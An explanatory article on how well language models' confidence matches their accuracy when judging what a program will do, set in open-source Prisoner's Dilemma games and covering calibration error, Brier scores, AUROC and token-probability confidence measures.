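# Calibration of language model confidence when judging what a program will do

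## Reading a rival's program before deciding whether to cooperate

A language model can read a program's source code and predict what the program will do without running it. Some of these predictions are wrong, so a user also wants the model's confidence, which is its stated probability that the prediction is correct. Calibration is how well these probabilities match the results. If a model is well calibrated, about eighty of every hundred predictions it makes at 80% confidence should turn out right. The question of calibration comes up in software engineering and in a part of game theory where players choose programs instead of moves, and each program can read its rival's code and act on what it finds.

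Suppose two AI agents, A and B, play a game in which each submits a Python program, and each program receives the other's code before it moves. A program moves by returning "C" (cooperate) or "D" (defect). If both return "C", each agent earns 3 points. If both return "D", each earns 1. If only one returns "D", its agent earns 5 and the other earns nothing. A's program sends B's code to a language model, asks whether B's program will cooperate, and acts on the reply. In this role the model is a reader, which judges a program's behaviour from its code without running it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) used these payoffs and this exchange of code in games between programs that language models had written. It separately tested how well models predict what a strategy program will do.

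### Why readable code makes cooperation possible

Without the exchange of code, A and B face the Prisoner's Dilemma, a puzzle that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed at the Rand Corporation in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry labels the payoffs T for temptation (here 5), R for reward (3), P for punishment (1) and S for sucker (0), and any game with T > R > P > S has the same structure. Suppose B cooperates: A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. Suppose B defects: A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection pays better either way, and the same holds for B, so two players who reason like this end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3. (For games of several rounds theorists add the condition 2R > T + S, here 6 > 5, so that taking turns at exploiting each other does not beat steady cooperation.)

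In a program game, also known as an open-source game, each player picks a program to act for them, and that program can read the other players' programs before acting. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, started from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. He then wrote a very short program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot and trace it back to earlier work by Howard and by McAfee.

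If both agents submit CliqueBot, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each agent earns 3. If B submits any other program instead, A's CliqueBot finds a mismatch and defects, so B earns at most 1, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) show in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Neither agent can gain by changing its program alone, so the pair is a program equilibrium, which means a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. The old argument for defection is valid if B's move stays fixed while A's varies, but once code is readable, B's move depends on what A submits. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because against a program that always returns "D", no program earns more than one that also returns "D".

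The programs have to finish running. Tennenholtz ensured this by using a small language without loops, while *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) allows a program that never halts to be mapped to a default move instead, such as "D".

### From matching text to judging behaviour

CliqueBot's cooperation is very easy to break because the program compares text. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), the program is called IsMeBot, and adding one comment to a copy makes the original defect against it, even though the comment doesn't change how the copy runs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) imagines a programmer from a different community who writes a slightly different CliqueBot. The two versions defect against each other, although both programmers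 wanted cooperation. A list of approved programs would help a little, but Barasz and colleagues object that somebody would then have to do all the reasoning in advance and outside the program.

A program needs to judge what its rival does, regardless of how the rival is written. Barasz and colleagues proposed FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it and cooperates only if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. If the underlying logic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. A failed search can mean that the opponent would defect or only that FairBot could not prove otherwise. FairBot defects in both cases, so it has a safe default when it cannot tell what the opponent will do.

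Proofs are hard to find outside small examples, and Cooper and colleagues point out that they may be impossible for something like a large neural network. Another option is to run the rival's program. If each program always runs the other, the chain of simulations never ends. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its move, so the chain eventually stops. Where A can safely run B's code, A may not need a reader.

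Hand-written rules for reading code have a poor reputation, and perhaps a poor record. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls an open tournament in 2013 in which programs received each other's source code, and the top three finishers ignored it and played at random. Luck had a lot to do with that ranking, since there were only 21 entries and each pair met once. A language model is a much more flexible reader than anything those entrants could write, and can see past a changed comment or a renamed variable. But Glass notes that its judgement is noisy, while proof was not. FairBot, which relies on proof, errs only by missing programs that would have cooperated. A language model can also make a false acceptance, judging that a program will cooperate when it will defect, and if A cooperates because of that judgement, it earns 0.

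### What a reader may have to judge

Questions about a program vary a good deal in difficulty. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds and B submits this:

```python
def strategy_function(my_history, opp_history,
                      my_program_code, opponent_program_code):
    betrayals = opp_history.count("D")
    if betrayals > 2:
        return "D"
    if len(my_history) == 9:
        return "D"
    return "C"
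```

The simplest question is what the program outputs for a given input. In the first round both histories are empty, and the program returns "C". Another question is what value a variable has partway through. If A has played C, D, C, D, C, then `betrayals` equals 2 in round six. A third is which branch the program takes at that point. Neither condition holds, so it reaches the last line. It is easy to tell that this program halts because it has no loop, but no method can determine this for every program.

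Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ask language models whether a program always cooperates, meaning that it plays "C" in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. B's program plays "C" in the first nine rounds but defects in the tenth, when its history contains nine moves, so the correct answer is no. A reader that notices the forgiving rule at the top and skims the rest will get this wrong.

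More precisely, A needs to know what B's program will do when its input is A's program. B's program above never looks at its rival's code, but one that does may cooperate only if A's program would cooperate with it, and what A's program does depends on the reader's answer to the same question about B. Glass observes that when both strategies are "share if and only if they would share with me", mutual sharing and mutual taking are both consistent outcomes, and no number of reasoning steps settles which one occurs. In his tournaments, the model that interpreted the strategies chose sharing because of its own disposition, since the strategies allowed either outcome.

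Knowing only that B will cooperate can also mislead A. If B's program cooperates with everyone, A earns 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. Barasz and colleagues therefore built a second program, PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it finds proofs that the opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot and that the opponent will defect against a program that always defects. Cooperation is worth sustaining when the rival's cooperation depends on it. Testing the rival against a program that always cooperates cannot detect this condition, because a strategy that repeats its opponent's last move and a strategy that always plays "C" will behave identically.

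### Verdict, confidence and abstention

When A asks about B's program, the reader can give a verdict ("it will cooperate"), state its confidence in that verdict, or abstain by answering "unknown". Confidence is the probability the reader assigns to its own verdict, so answering "it will defect" with 90% confidence means it puts the chance of cooperation at 10%.

Two experiments close to A's situation collected only verdicts. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told their models, which included GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, to respond with only "yes" or "no". Glass had Claude Opus 4.6 interpret strategies written in ordinary English, not code, and decide whether to share or take. He then gave the same 81 decisions to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Any two of the three models agreed on roughly 94 to 98% of them. This agreement doesn't show that the models were accurate, because nothing outside the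 models determines the right answer in this game. But they disagreed only on five decisions that Glass describes as borderline, and the models could not flag a case as borderline because they had to choose between two words.

Two hypothetical readers can illustrate how much a stated confidence would add to a verdict. Each judges the same hundred programs and gets 85 right. This accuracy is realistic because o4-mini, the best model Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested, scored between 84 and 88%, depending on how heavily they disguised the names in the code. One reader states 95% confidence in every verdict, while the other uses two confidence levels.

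| Reader | Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 95% | 100 | 85 | 15 |
| Varying | 95% | 70 | 67 | 3 |
| Varying | 60% | 30 | 18 | 12 |

With the varying reader, A can act on the seventy confident verdicts and expect about three mistakes. It can treat the other thirty as unknown and defect, run the code in a sandbox, or ask B for a simpler program. This lowers coverage, the share of programs on which A has a verdict to act on, to 70%. Eighteen of those thirty verdicts were right, and some of them would have led to profitable cooperation. A can't separate the constant reader's verdicts this way, because they all have 95% confidence, whether right or wrong. Any seventy that A picks will contain ten or eleven mistakes on average. People tend to accept wrong outputs like these because the system expressed high confidence in them. *An Empirical Study of Security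 Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026), which deals with models that write code, calls this False Trust.

The constant reader is overconfident by ten percentage points, which is easily fixed by replacing every 95% with 85%, so that its confidence equals its accuracy. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), a paper on models that revise code, describes a well-calibrated model as one whose confidence approximates its observed rate of correct answers. The corrected reader meets that standard, but its confidence still doesn't help A separate good verdicts from bad, because it is the same for every program. The varying reader's confidence does separate them, an ability called discrimination. An agent that must decide case by case whether to trust a verdict needs discrimination to sort the programs and calibration to work out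 how many points to expect when the confidence is 95% or 60%.

A reader can follow a program's code correctly and still have low confidence about what it will do, because the program may act randomly. Of the 239 strategies that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used, 85 involve randomness, and the models were significantly less accurate on those than on the deterministic ones. If B's program flips a fair coin to choose its next move, a reader that understands it perfectly should still put 50% on each move. Another reader might arrive at 50% because it lost track of a loop. Both estimates give A the same basis for choosing its next move, but studying the code more closely can improve only the second.

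There are several ways to measure a model's confidence in its answer. Stated confidence is a number or percentage that the model writes out, usually because the prompt asks for one. Token-level confidence is computed from the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens (words or pieces of words) of its answer, such as "yes" rather than "no". Sample agreement is how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. If it judges a rival's program ten times and answers "cooperate" in eight, the agreement is 80%. Agreement can be 100% even when the answer is wrong, because the model can make the same mistake every time.

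## How calibration is scored

Scoring a reader takes two numbers for each program it judged: the confidence c, between 0 and 1, and the outcome y, which is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. A reader is perfectly calibrated if, at every confidence level p,

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p.$$

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give this definition for neural networks that classify inputs in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They also point out that it can't be checked exactly with a finite number of predictions, because confidence can take any value between 0 and 1. In practice people estimate how far a reader is from this ideal, and which of two readers appears better calibrated can depend on the estimate used.

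### Ten judgements

The invented reader below judged ten strategy programs and got seven right. Call it the graded reader, because it uses three levels of confidence.

| Program | Verdict | What the program did | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperated | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | defects | defected | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | cooperates | cooperated | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | defects | defected | 0.9 | 1 |
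| 5 | cooperates | cooperated | 0.8 | 1 |
| 6 | defects | defected | 0.8 | 1 |
| 7 | cooperates | defected | 0.8 | 0 |
| 8 | defects | cooperated | 0.8 | 0 |
| 9 | cooperates | cooperated | 0.6 | 1 |
| 10 | cooperates | defected | 0.6 | 0 |

### Expected calibration error

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), divide the range from 0 to 1 into M bins, usually of equal width, and put each judgement in the bin that contains its confidence. Then take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of judgements:

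$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here N is the total number of judgements and n_m is the number in bin m. With ten bins, the graded reader's judgements fall into three.

| Confidence | Judgements | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 4 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.1 |

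The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy column against the confidence column. If the reader is perfectly calibrated, all the points lie on the diagonal.

ECE ignores the direction of each gap. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) therefore also reports a signed calibration gap, which is the average of c − y. The graded reader's average confidence is 0.80 and its accuracy is 0.70, so its signed gap is +0.10. This is smaller than the ECE because the reader's underconfidence at 0.9 cancels some of its overconfidence at 0.8 and 0.6. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* notes that if the signed gap equals the ECE, all the miscalibration is overconfidence.

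A base-rate reader that gave the same ten verdicts but reported 0.7 for all of them would have an ECE of zero, because all ten would fall in one bin where confidence and accuracy are both 0.7. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, use the same numbers to explain that calibration is a property of a population of answers. The base-rate reader has a better ECE than the graded reader, which scores 0.18. But like the constant reader after its correction to 85%, the base-rate reader has no discrimination, whereas the graded reader's confidence levels pick out a group of four verdicts that were all correct.

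### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A right verdict at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and a right verdict at 0.8 adds 0.04. A wrong verdict at 0.8 adds 0.64. Over the ten programs the sum is 1.92, so B = 0.192. The base-rate reader gets 0.09 for each of its seven right verdicts and 0.49 for each of its three wrong ones, which gives B = 0.210. The Brier score therefore ranks the graded reader first, while ECE ranks it second. (Programs 7 and 8 cost the same 0.64 each, even though only program 7 is a false acceptance. None of the scores here knows anything about the payoffs of the game.)

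The Brier score combines several things, and it splits exactly into three terms once the judgements are in groups with the same confidence. Write c_k for the confidence of group k, a_k for its accuracy, n_k for its size and ā for the overall accuracy:

$$B = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{base rate}}$$

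The calibration term measures the same gaps as ECE, but squared. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies spread out around the overall accuracy, and it lowers the score because a reader that separates safe verdicts from risky ones is more useful. The base-rate term depends only on how many verdicts are right. (Base rate here means the reader's accuracy. The share of programs that cooperate is a different number.)

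For the graded reader, the three terms give 0.042 − 0.060 + 0.210 = 0.192. For the base-rate reader, they give 0 − 0 + 0.210 = 0.210. Replacing the graded reader's every 0.9 with 1.0, and every 0.8 and 0.6 with 0.5, would remove the calibration term and lower B to 0.150. Relabelling the existing groups can't lower B any further, so the reader would have to sort the programs better. The correction also looks better here than it would on new programs, because it is scored on the same ten outcomes used to choose it.

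### Skill against a constant forecast

A Brier score of 0.192 means little until it has something to stand next to. The usual comparison is a forecast that always equals the overall accuracy, which is exactly what the base-rate reader does. Its score is B_ref = ā(1 − ā), and the skill score is the improvement over it:

$$SS = \frac{B_{\mathrm{ref}} - B}{B_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

The graded reader's skill is (0.210 − 0.192) / 0.210, or about 0.09. A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, the base-rate reader has a skill of 0, and negative skill means that a user would do better to use the average accuracy than the individual confidences. A small positive skill can still be good. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) mention in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, and that the journalism site 538 had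 a skill of about 0.13 on World Cup games.

Spiess and colleagues studied the code-writing models GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, and their results show why skill should be reported alongside ECE. They applied Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to past judgements so that confidence better matches accuracy. Average ECE across all their settings fell from 0.32 to 0.03. But where the original confidence had little to do with correctness, the fitted curve pushed every value towards the base rate, which they call "bucket collapse". When GPT-3.5 completed lines of code and stated its confidence, scaling raised its skill from −0.92 to 0.00, so the confidence was no longer misleading but was still uninformative. They leave out the ECE wherever the scaled skill is below 0.05, which seems like the right policy.

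### AUROC and discrimination

Take one right verdict and one wrong verdict at random. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the right verdict has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{\text{right}} > c^{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{\text{right}} = c^{\text{wrong}})$$

The graded reader has seven right verdicts and three wrong ones, which make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong verdict. The right verdict has higher confidence in 14 pairs, the two tie in 5, and the wrong verdict has higher confidence in 2. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (14 + 2.5) / 21, or about 0.79. The base-rate reader ties in every pair and gets 0.5, which is what coin flips would get on average.

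AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If the graded reader halved every number it reported, its ECE would rise to 0.30 and its AUROC would stay at 0.79. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) shows the same effect with two simulated image classifiers that predict identical labels, one with shifted confidences. They have the same AUROC despite different ECEs, so ECE can be a poor guide to how well confidence detects errors.

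Confidence can also be well calibrated without distinguishing good programs from bad ones. In the security study, which concerns generated code, one kind of confidence was the share of twenty programs generated for a task that passed testing. Each of the twenty received that same share as its confidence. This number is perfectly calibrated for the task by construction, but it cannot distinguish a secure program from an insecure one within the same batch.

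### A measure that rewards overconfidence

Some papers use the name ECE for something else, the average absolute difference between outcome and confidence:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|y_i - c_i|$$

*Open the Oyster* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula in a study of models predicting what programs do. The formula is equivalent to binned ECE with each judgement in its own bin. But the accuracy of a single judgement can only be 1 or 0, so a confidence of 0.7 looks miscalibrated whether the judgement is right or wrong.

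To see the damage, add a certain reader that gives the same ten verdicts with confidence 1.0 each time.

| Score | Graded reader | Base-rate reader (always 0.7) | Certain reader (always 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Binned ECE (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.192 | 0.210 | 0.300 |
| Skill score (higher is better) | 0.09 | 0 | −0.43 |
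| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean absolute difference (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

The base-rate reader's confidence matches its accuracy, but it gets the worst mean absolute difference, 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The certain reader gets the best, 0.3, although it always reports full confidence and is wrong three times in ten. It scores better than even the graded reader, whose confidence carries real information.

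The algebra behind this is short. Suppose a verdict has probability p of being right and the reader reports q. The expected absolute difference is

$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q = p + q(1-2p),$$

which is a straight line in q. If p is above one half, the line slopes down, and the best report is q = 1 whether p is 0.51 or 0.99. The expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Its derivative with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the minimum is at q = p and honesty is the best policy. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Binned ECE is not one, since a reader can bring it close to zero by always reporting its average accuracy, but at least it does not favour the certain reader over the honest one.

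A reader that always reports 1.0 gets a mean absolute difference equal to its error rate, so if one model beats another on this measure, the difference may come mostly from accuracy. The usual skill score calculates its baseline from accuracy, but *Open the Oyster* uses average confidence. On the ten judgements, this would lower the baseline from 0.210 to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.160 and the graded reader's skill from 0.09 to −0.20. As average confidence approaches 1, this baseline approaches zero, so an overconfident reader's score can become hugely negative.

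### Bins and small samples

Even the standard ECE depends on choices that papers often leave out. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) observes that the original 2015 definition was ambiguous about how to implement the binning. The graded reader's ECE, for example, depends heavily on how boundary values are binned, even when its answers stay the same. With five bins of width 0.2, putting a confidence that falls on a boundary into the lower bin keeps the three levels separate and gives an ECE of 0.18. Putting it into the upper bin groups 0.8 with 0.9, so underconfidence at 0.9 cancels some of the overconfidence at 0.8 and the ECE drops to 0.10.

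Some researchers prefer equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of judgements. With two bins of five, one of the four programs at 0.8 has to go in the same bin as the four at 0.9. The ECE is 0.22 if the reader judged that program correctly and 0.10 if not.

An example with ten judgements is extreme, but the choice of bins also affects the ECE in larger samples because language models often give round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence from 0 to 100 on questions unrelated to code. Each model's three most common values made up 78 to 92% of its answers. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the ECE was 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten equal-mass bins.

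Chance also adds to the score. Suppose a perfectly calibrated reader reports 0.7 for each of ten new programs. It will not always get exactly seven right, and any deviation counts as calibration error. Its ECE averages about 0.11, falling to about 0.04 with a hundred programs and 0.01 with a thousand, if all the judgements fall in one bin. Using more bins leaves fewer judgements in each, which increases the noise. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that the squared version of the error has a bias of roughly the number of bins divided by the number of judgements, and recommends an estimator that subtracts it.

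In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 predictions and fifteen equal-width bins in each run. The measured ECE was consistently well above the true value of zero. They found that this bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, that equal-mass bins reduce it, and that the best number of bins grows with sample size. An ECE of 0.05 in a small study may therefore come from a slightly miscalibrated model or a perfectly calibrated one.

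### Comparing numbers from different papers

Researchers have not agreed on one remedy. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses equal-mass bins and a formula that gives eleven bins for a thousand questions. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) follows a method from Roelofs and colleagues that keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) uses ten equal-width bins for its main results and tries several alternatives, including one that sets the number of bins to the cube root of the sample size. Because the binning differs, an ECE of 0.08 in one of these papers and 0.10 in another might come from equally well-calibrated models.

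Accuracy is a bigger obstacle. A reader that always reports 1.0 has an ECE of 0.05 on programs it judges correctly 95% of the time, but 0.40 on programs it judges correctly 60% of the time. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can look deceptively good when accuracy is high. The Brier score has the same weakness. At 95% accuracy, a constant forecast of 0.95 takes no skill but scores 0.0475, far better than the graded reader's 0.192. The mix of programs matters too. If nine in ten cooperate, a reader can be perfectly calibrated by answering "cooperates" at 90% confidence every time, without looking at the code.

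The skill score adjusts for accuracy, but it doesn't make readers fully comparable. Suppose a stronger reader gives the same ten confidences as the graded reader but also gets programs 8 and 10 right, leaving only program 7 wrong. Its accuracy rises from 70 to 90% and its Brier score improves from 0.192 to 0.112. But its skill falls from 0.09 to −0.24, because it now has to beat a constant forecast of 0.9, and its AUROC falls from 0.79 to 0.61. Most agents would still prefer the stronger reader. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argue from results on image classifiers that AUROCs for spotting errors can't be compared across models, because each model makes its own mistakes and so each AUROC measures success at a different problem.

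Papers may also differ in which answers they leave out of the calculation. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) computes accuracy over every response but confidence scores only over responses that contain a valid number. If a model tends to omit the number on hard programs, its calibration will look better than it is.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. Researchers could solve much of the problem by publishing the confidence and outcome for every judgement, so that anyone could recompute any score.

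Comparisons within one paper are safer, as long as the programs and the binning stay the same. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) computed ECE under five binning rules for a decision model called Laya. The ECE of the original confidences ranged from 0.133 to 0.156, but it was higher than that of both recalibrated versions under every rule. Dai and Wang's ranking of confidence scales was similarly stable, even though the individual ECEs changed with the number of bins.

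## Where the confidence number comes from

One model can give several confidence numbers for the same verdict, and they can differ widely. Most experiments comparing these numbers had a model write a program from a description and then tested the program, so they measure confidence in code the model wrote. Agent A's reader judges code that somebody else wrote, so not all of the findings apply to it.

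### Probabilities of the answer's tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Suppose an answer has L tokens, to which the model assigned probabilities p₁ to p_L. The simplest ways to turn them into one number are

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} p_j, \qquad \text{product} = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p_j, \qquad \text{minimum} = \min_j p_j.$$

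If an answer has ten tokens with a probability of 0.98 each, the mean is 0.98 and the product is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. Longer answers and a single doubtful token affect the three numbers very differently.

| Answer | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens at 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 9 tokens at 0.98, one at 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 100 tokens at 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
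| 99 tokens at 0.98, one at 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.50 |

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer, even if every token is likely. Their mean doesn't shrink with length, but one unlikely token among a hundred barely changes it. Some researchers use the L-th root of the product, where L is the number of tokens. This is called the length-normalised probability, and it behaves much like the mean.

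None of these numbers has to equal the chance that the answer is right. The product is the probability that the model writes that exact wording. Suppose a reader always judges B's program correctly but phrases its verdict in five equally likely ways. Each phrasing has a product of 0.2, although the verdict is always right. Another reader might give the same wrong verdict in the same words every time, and its product would be 1.

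Training explains some of the mismatch. Spiess and colleagues found that code models are well calibrated about the next token, which they are trained to predict. A probability of 0.98 is therefore a decent estimate of how often that token would come next in similar text, but a poor estimate of whether the finished code works. When GPT-3.5 completed single lines in real Python projects, only 52% of the completions with a mean token probability above 0.9 passed the tests.

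GPT-3.5 is an old model, but its results show how much calibration depends on answer length. On line completions, 33% passed, and the product of the token probabilities had an ECE of 0.15, while their mean had 0.46. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems that each require a whole function, 72% passed, and the product had an ECE of 0.71, while the mean had 0.14. An ECE of 0.71 at a 72% pass rate means that nearly all the products were close to zero, as expected for longer answers. The product looked better on single lines largely because it happened to be closer to the pass rate.

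All of these measures need the token probabilities. Anyone running an open-weight model can compute them, but some commercial services don't return them.

### Why most code tokens carry no information about correctness

In an example from *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025), CodeLlama 7B assigned a higher probability to an incorrect program than to the correct reference solution. The task was to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. The incorrect program, written by a model, looped over `range(1, len(lst), 2)`, which visits the odd positions. Changing the 1 to 0 would fix it. All its other tokens could appear unchanged in a correct solution, and Python's syntax makes many of them easy to predict.

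One wrong operator can break a program, so correctness depends on a few positions in the text. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) calls this property token fragility. An average over the whole text gives those positions little weight.

Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, compared the average token probability of programs that passed their tests with that of programs that failed. They tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of Python problems. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 problems with strengthened tests, CodeLlama's programs had an average token probability of 0.962 when they passed and 0.956 when they failed. The difference is statistically significant, but the standard deviation within each group was about twice as large (0.012 to 0.014), so the average helps very little in judging a single program.

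On BigCodeBench, a harder set that relies on software libraries, the order reversed for CodeLlama and QwenCoder. CodeLlama's failing programs averaged 0.956 and its passing ones 0.943. Rathnasuriya and Yang then kept only the tenth of programs with the highest averages. None of the programs they kept from these two models passed, though 6.5% of CodeLlama's and 8.2% of QwenCoder's passed overall. The same filter had raised CodeLlama's accuracy on MBPP+ from 46% to 66%.

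Rescaling can't fix this. On BigCodeBench, Platt scaling cut the Brier score of CodeLlama's average from 0.856 to 0.061, but the skill score afterwards was about 0.001, so the scaled confidence was barely better than predicting the pass rate for every program. Further training can also raise confidence without making it more informative. After instruction tuning, the average on OpenCoder's failing programs rose from 0.87 to 0.92, while its AUROC stayed near chance (0.52 before, 0.51 after).

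### Entropy over the most uncertain tokens

If a few positions decide whether a program works, it makes sense to look only at the tokens where the model was least certain. The minimum probability does this crudely, since a token can be improbable for harmless reasons, such as an unusual variable name. Entropy takes account of all the tokens the model could have written at a position t:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v)$$

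If the model puts 0.98 on one token and 0.02 on another, the entropy is about 0.10. An even split between two tokens gives 0.69. *Code Is More Than Text* averages the five highest entropies in a program, so that one harmless spike doesn't determine the score by itself.

Averaging entropy over only the top five tokens worked better than averaging it over every token. When Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote programs in C++, Java, Go and JavaScript, the top-five average had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.69, compared with 0.51 to 0.62 for the average over every token. With Qwen3-14B, the top-five average had a mean AUROC of 0.728 across four sets of Python problems. That matched the best method that compares repeated samples, and on HumanEval it took 2.3 seconds per problem instead of 7.1.

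The same experiment separated code from comments. Entropy on code tokens alone had an AUROC of 0.716, while entropy on comments alone had 0.375, which is worse than chance. Programs with high-entropy comments were more often correct than programs with low-entropy comments. Removing the comments still lowered the overall score slightly, so it isn't obvious what a user should do with them.

Entropy is not a probability, and *Code Is More Than Text* reports no ECE or Brier score. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) convert entropy to a number between 0 and 1. At each position, they take the K most likely tokens, divide their entropy by its maximum, log K, and subtract the result from 1. The program's confidence is the lowest of these values. Among the measures computed from the generated program's token probabilities, this one ranked programs best in 12 of 15 combinations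 of model and benchmark. A score between 0 and 1 can still be poorly calibrated, and this one had an ECE of 0.538 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Python problems.

### The answer token after a chain of reasoning

A model judging what a program will do may only need to answer "yes" or "no", so its token-level confidence can be the probability it assigns to that one word. This avoids averaging over hundreds of irrelevant tokens. But if the model reasons before it answers, it tends to assign the final word a probability near 1, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

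Suppose a model is asked whether a program always cooperates, and the program cooperates for nine rounds and then defects in the tenth. In seven of every ten attempts, the model notices the defection and writes "so the program returns D in round ten". Almost any answer except "no" would contradict that sentence, so "no" might get a probability of 0.99. In the other three attempts, the model overlooks the last-round condition, writes that the program returns "C" throughout, and gives "yes" a probability of 0.99. The answer token has the same probability in every attempt, but the answer is wrong in three out of ten.

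Write r for a chain of reasoning and a for the answer. The probability that the model gives answer a, whatever it writes on the way, is

$$P(a \mid \text{program}) = \sum_r P(r \mid \text{program})\,P(a \mid \text{program}, r).$$

Averaged over the chains of reasoning the model might write, the probability of "no" is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70. The probability of the answer token is only the second factor in one of these products, 0.99 or 0.01, depending on which chain the model wrote. Most of the uncertainty is about which chain it will write, and that is settled before it reaches the answer. Asking for an immediate answer would avoid this effect, but the confidence would then apply to a judgement made without working through the code.

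### Asking whether the answer is true

Another approach is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true. The confidence is the probability of "yes", or of "True" if the options are True and False. This requires a second call to the model and still needs token probabilities. Because the question is about correctness, a verdict no longer loses probability when the model could have phrased it differently.

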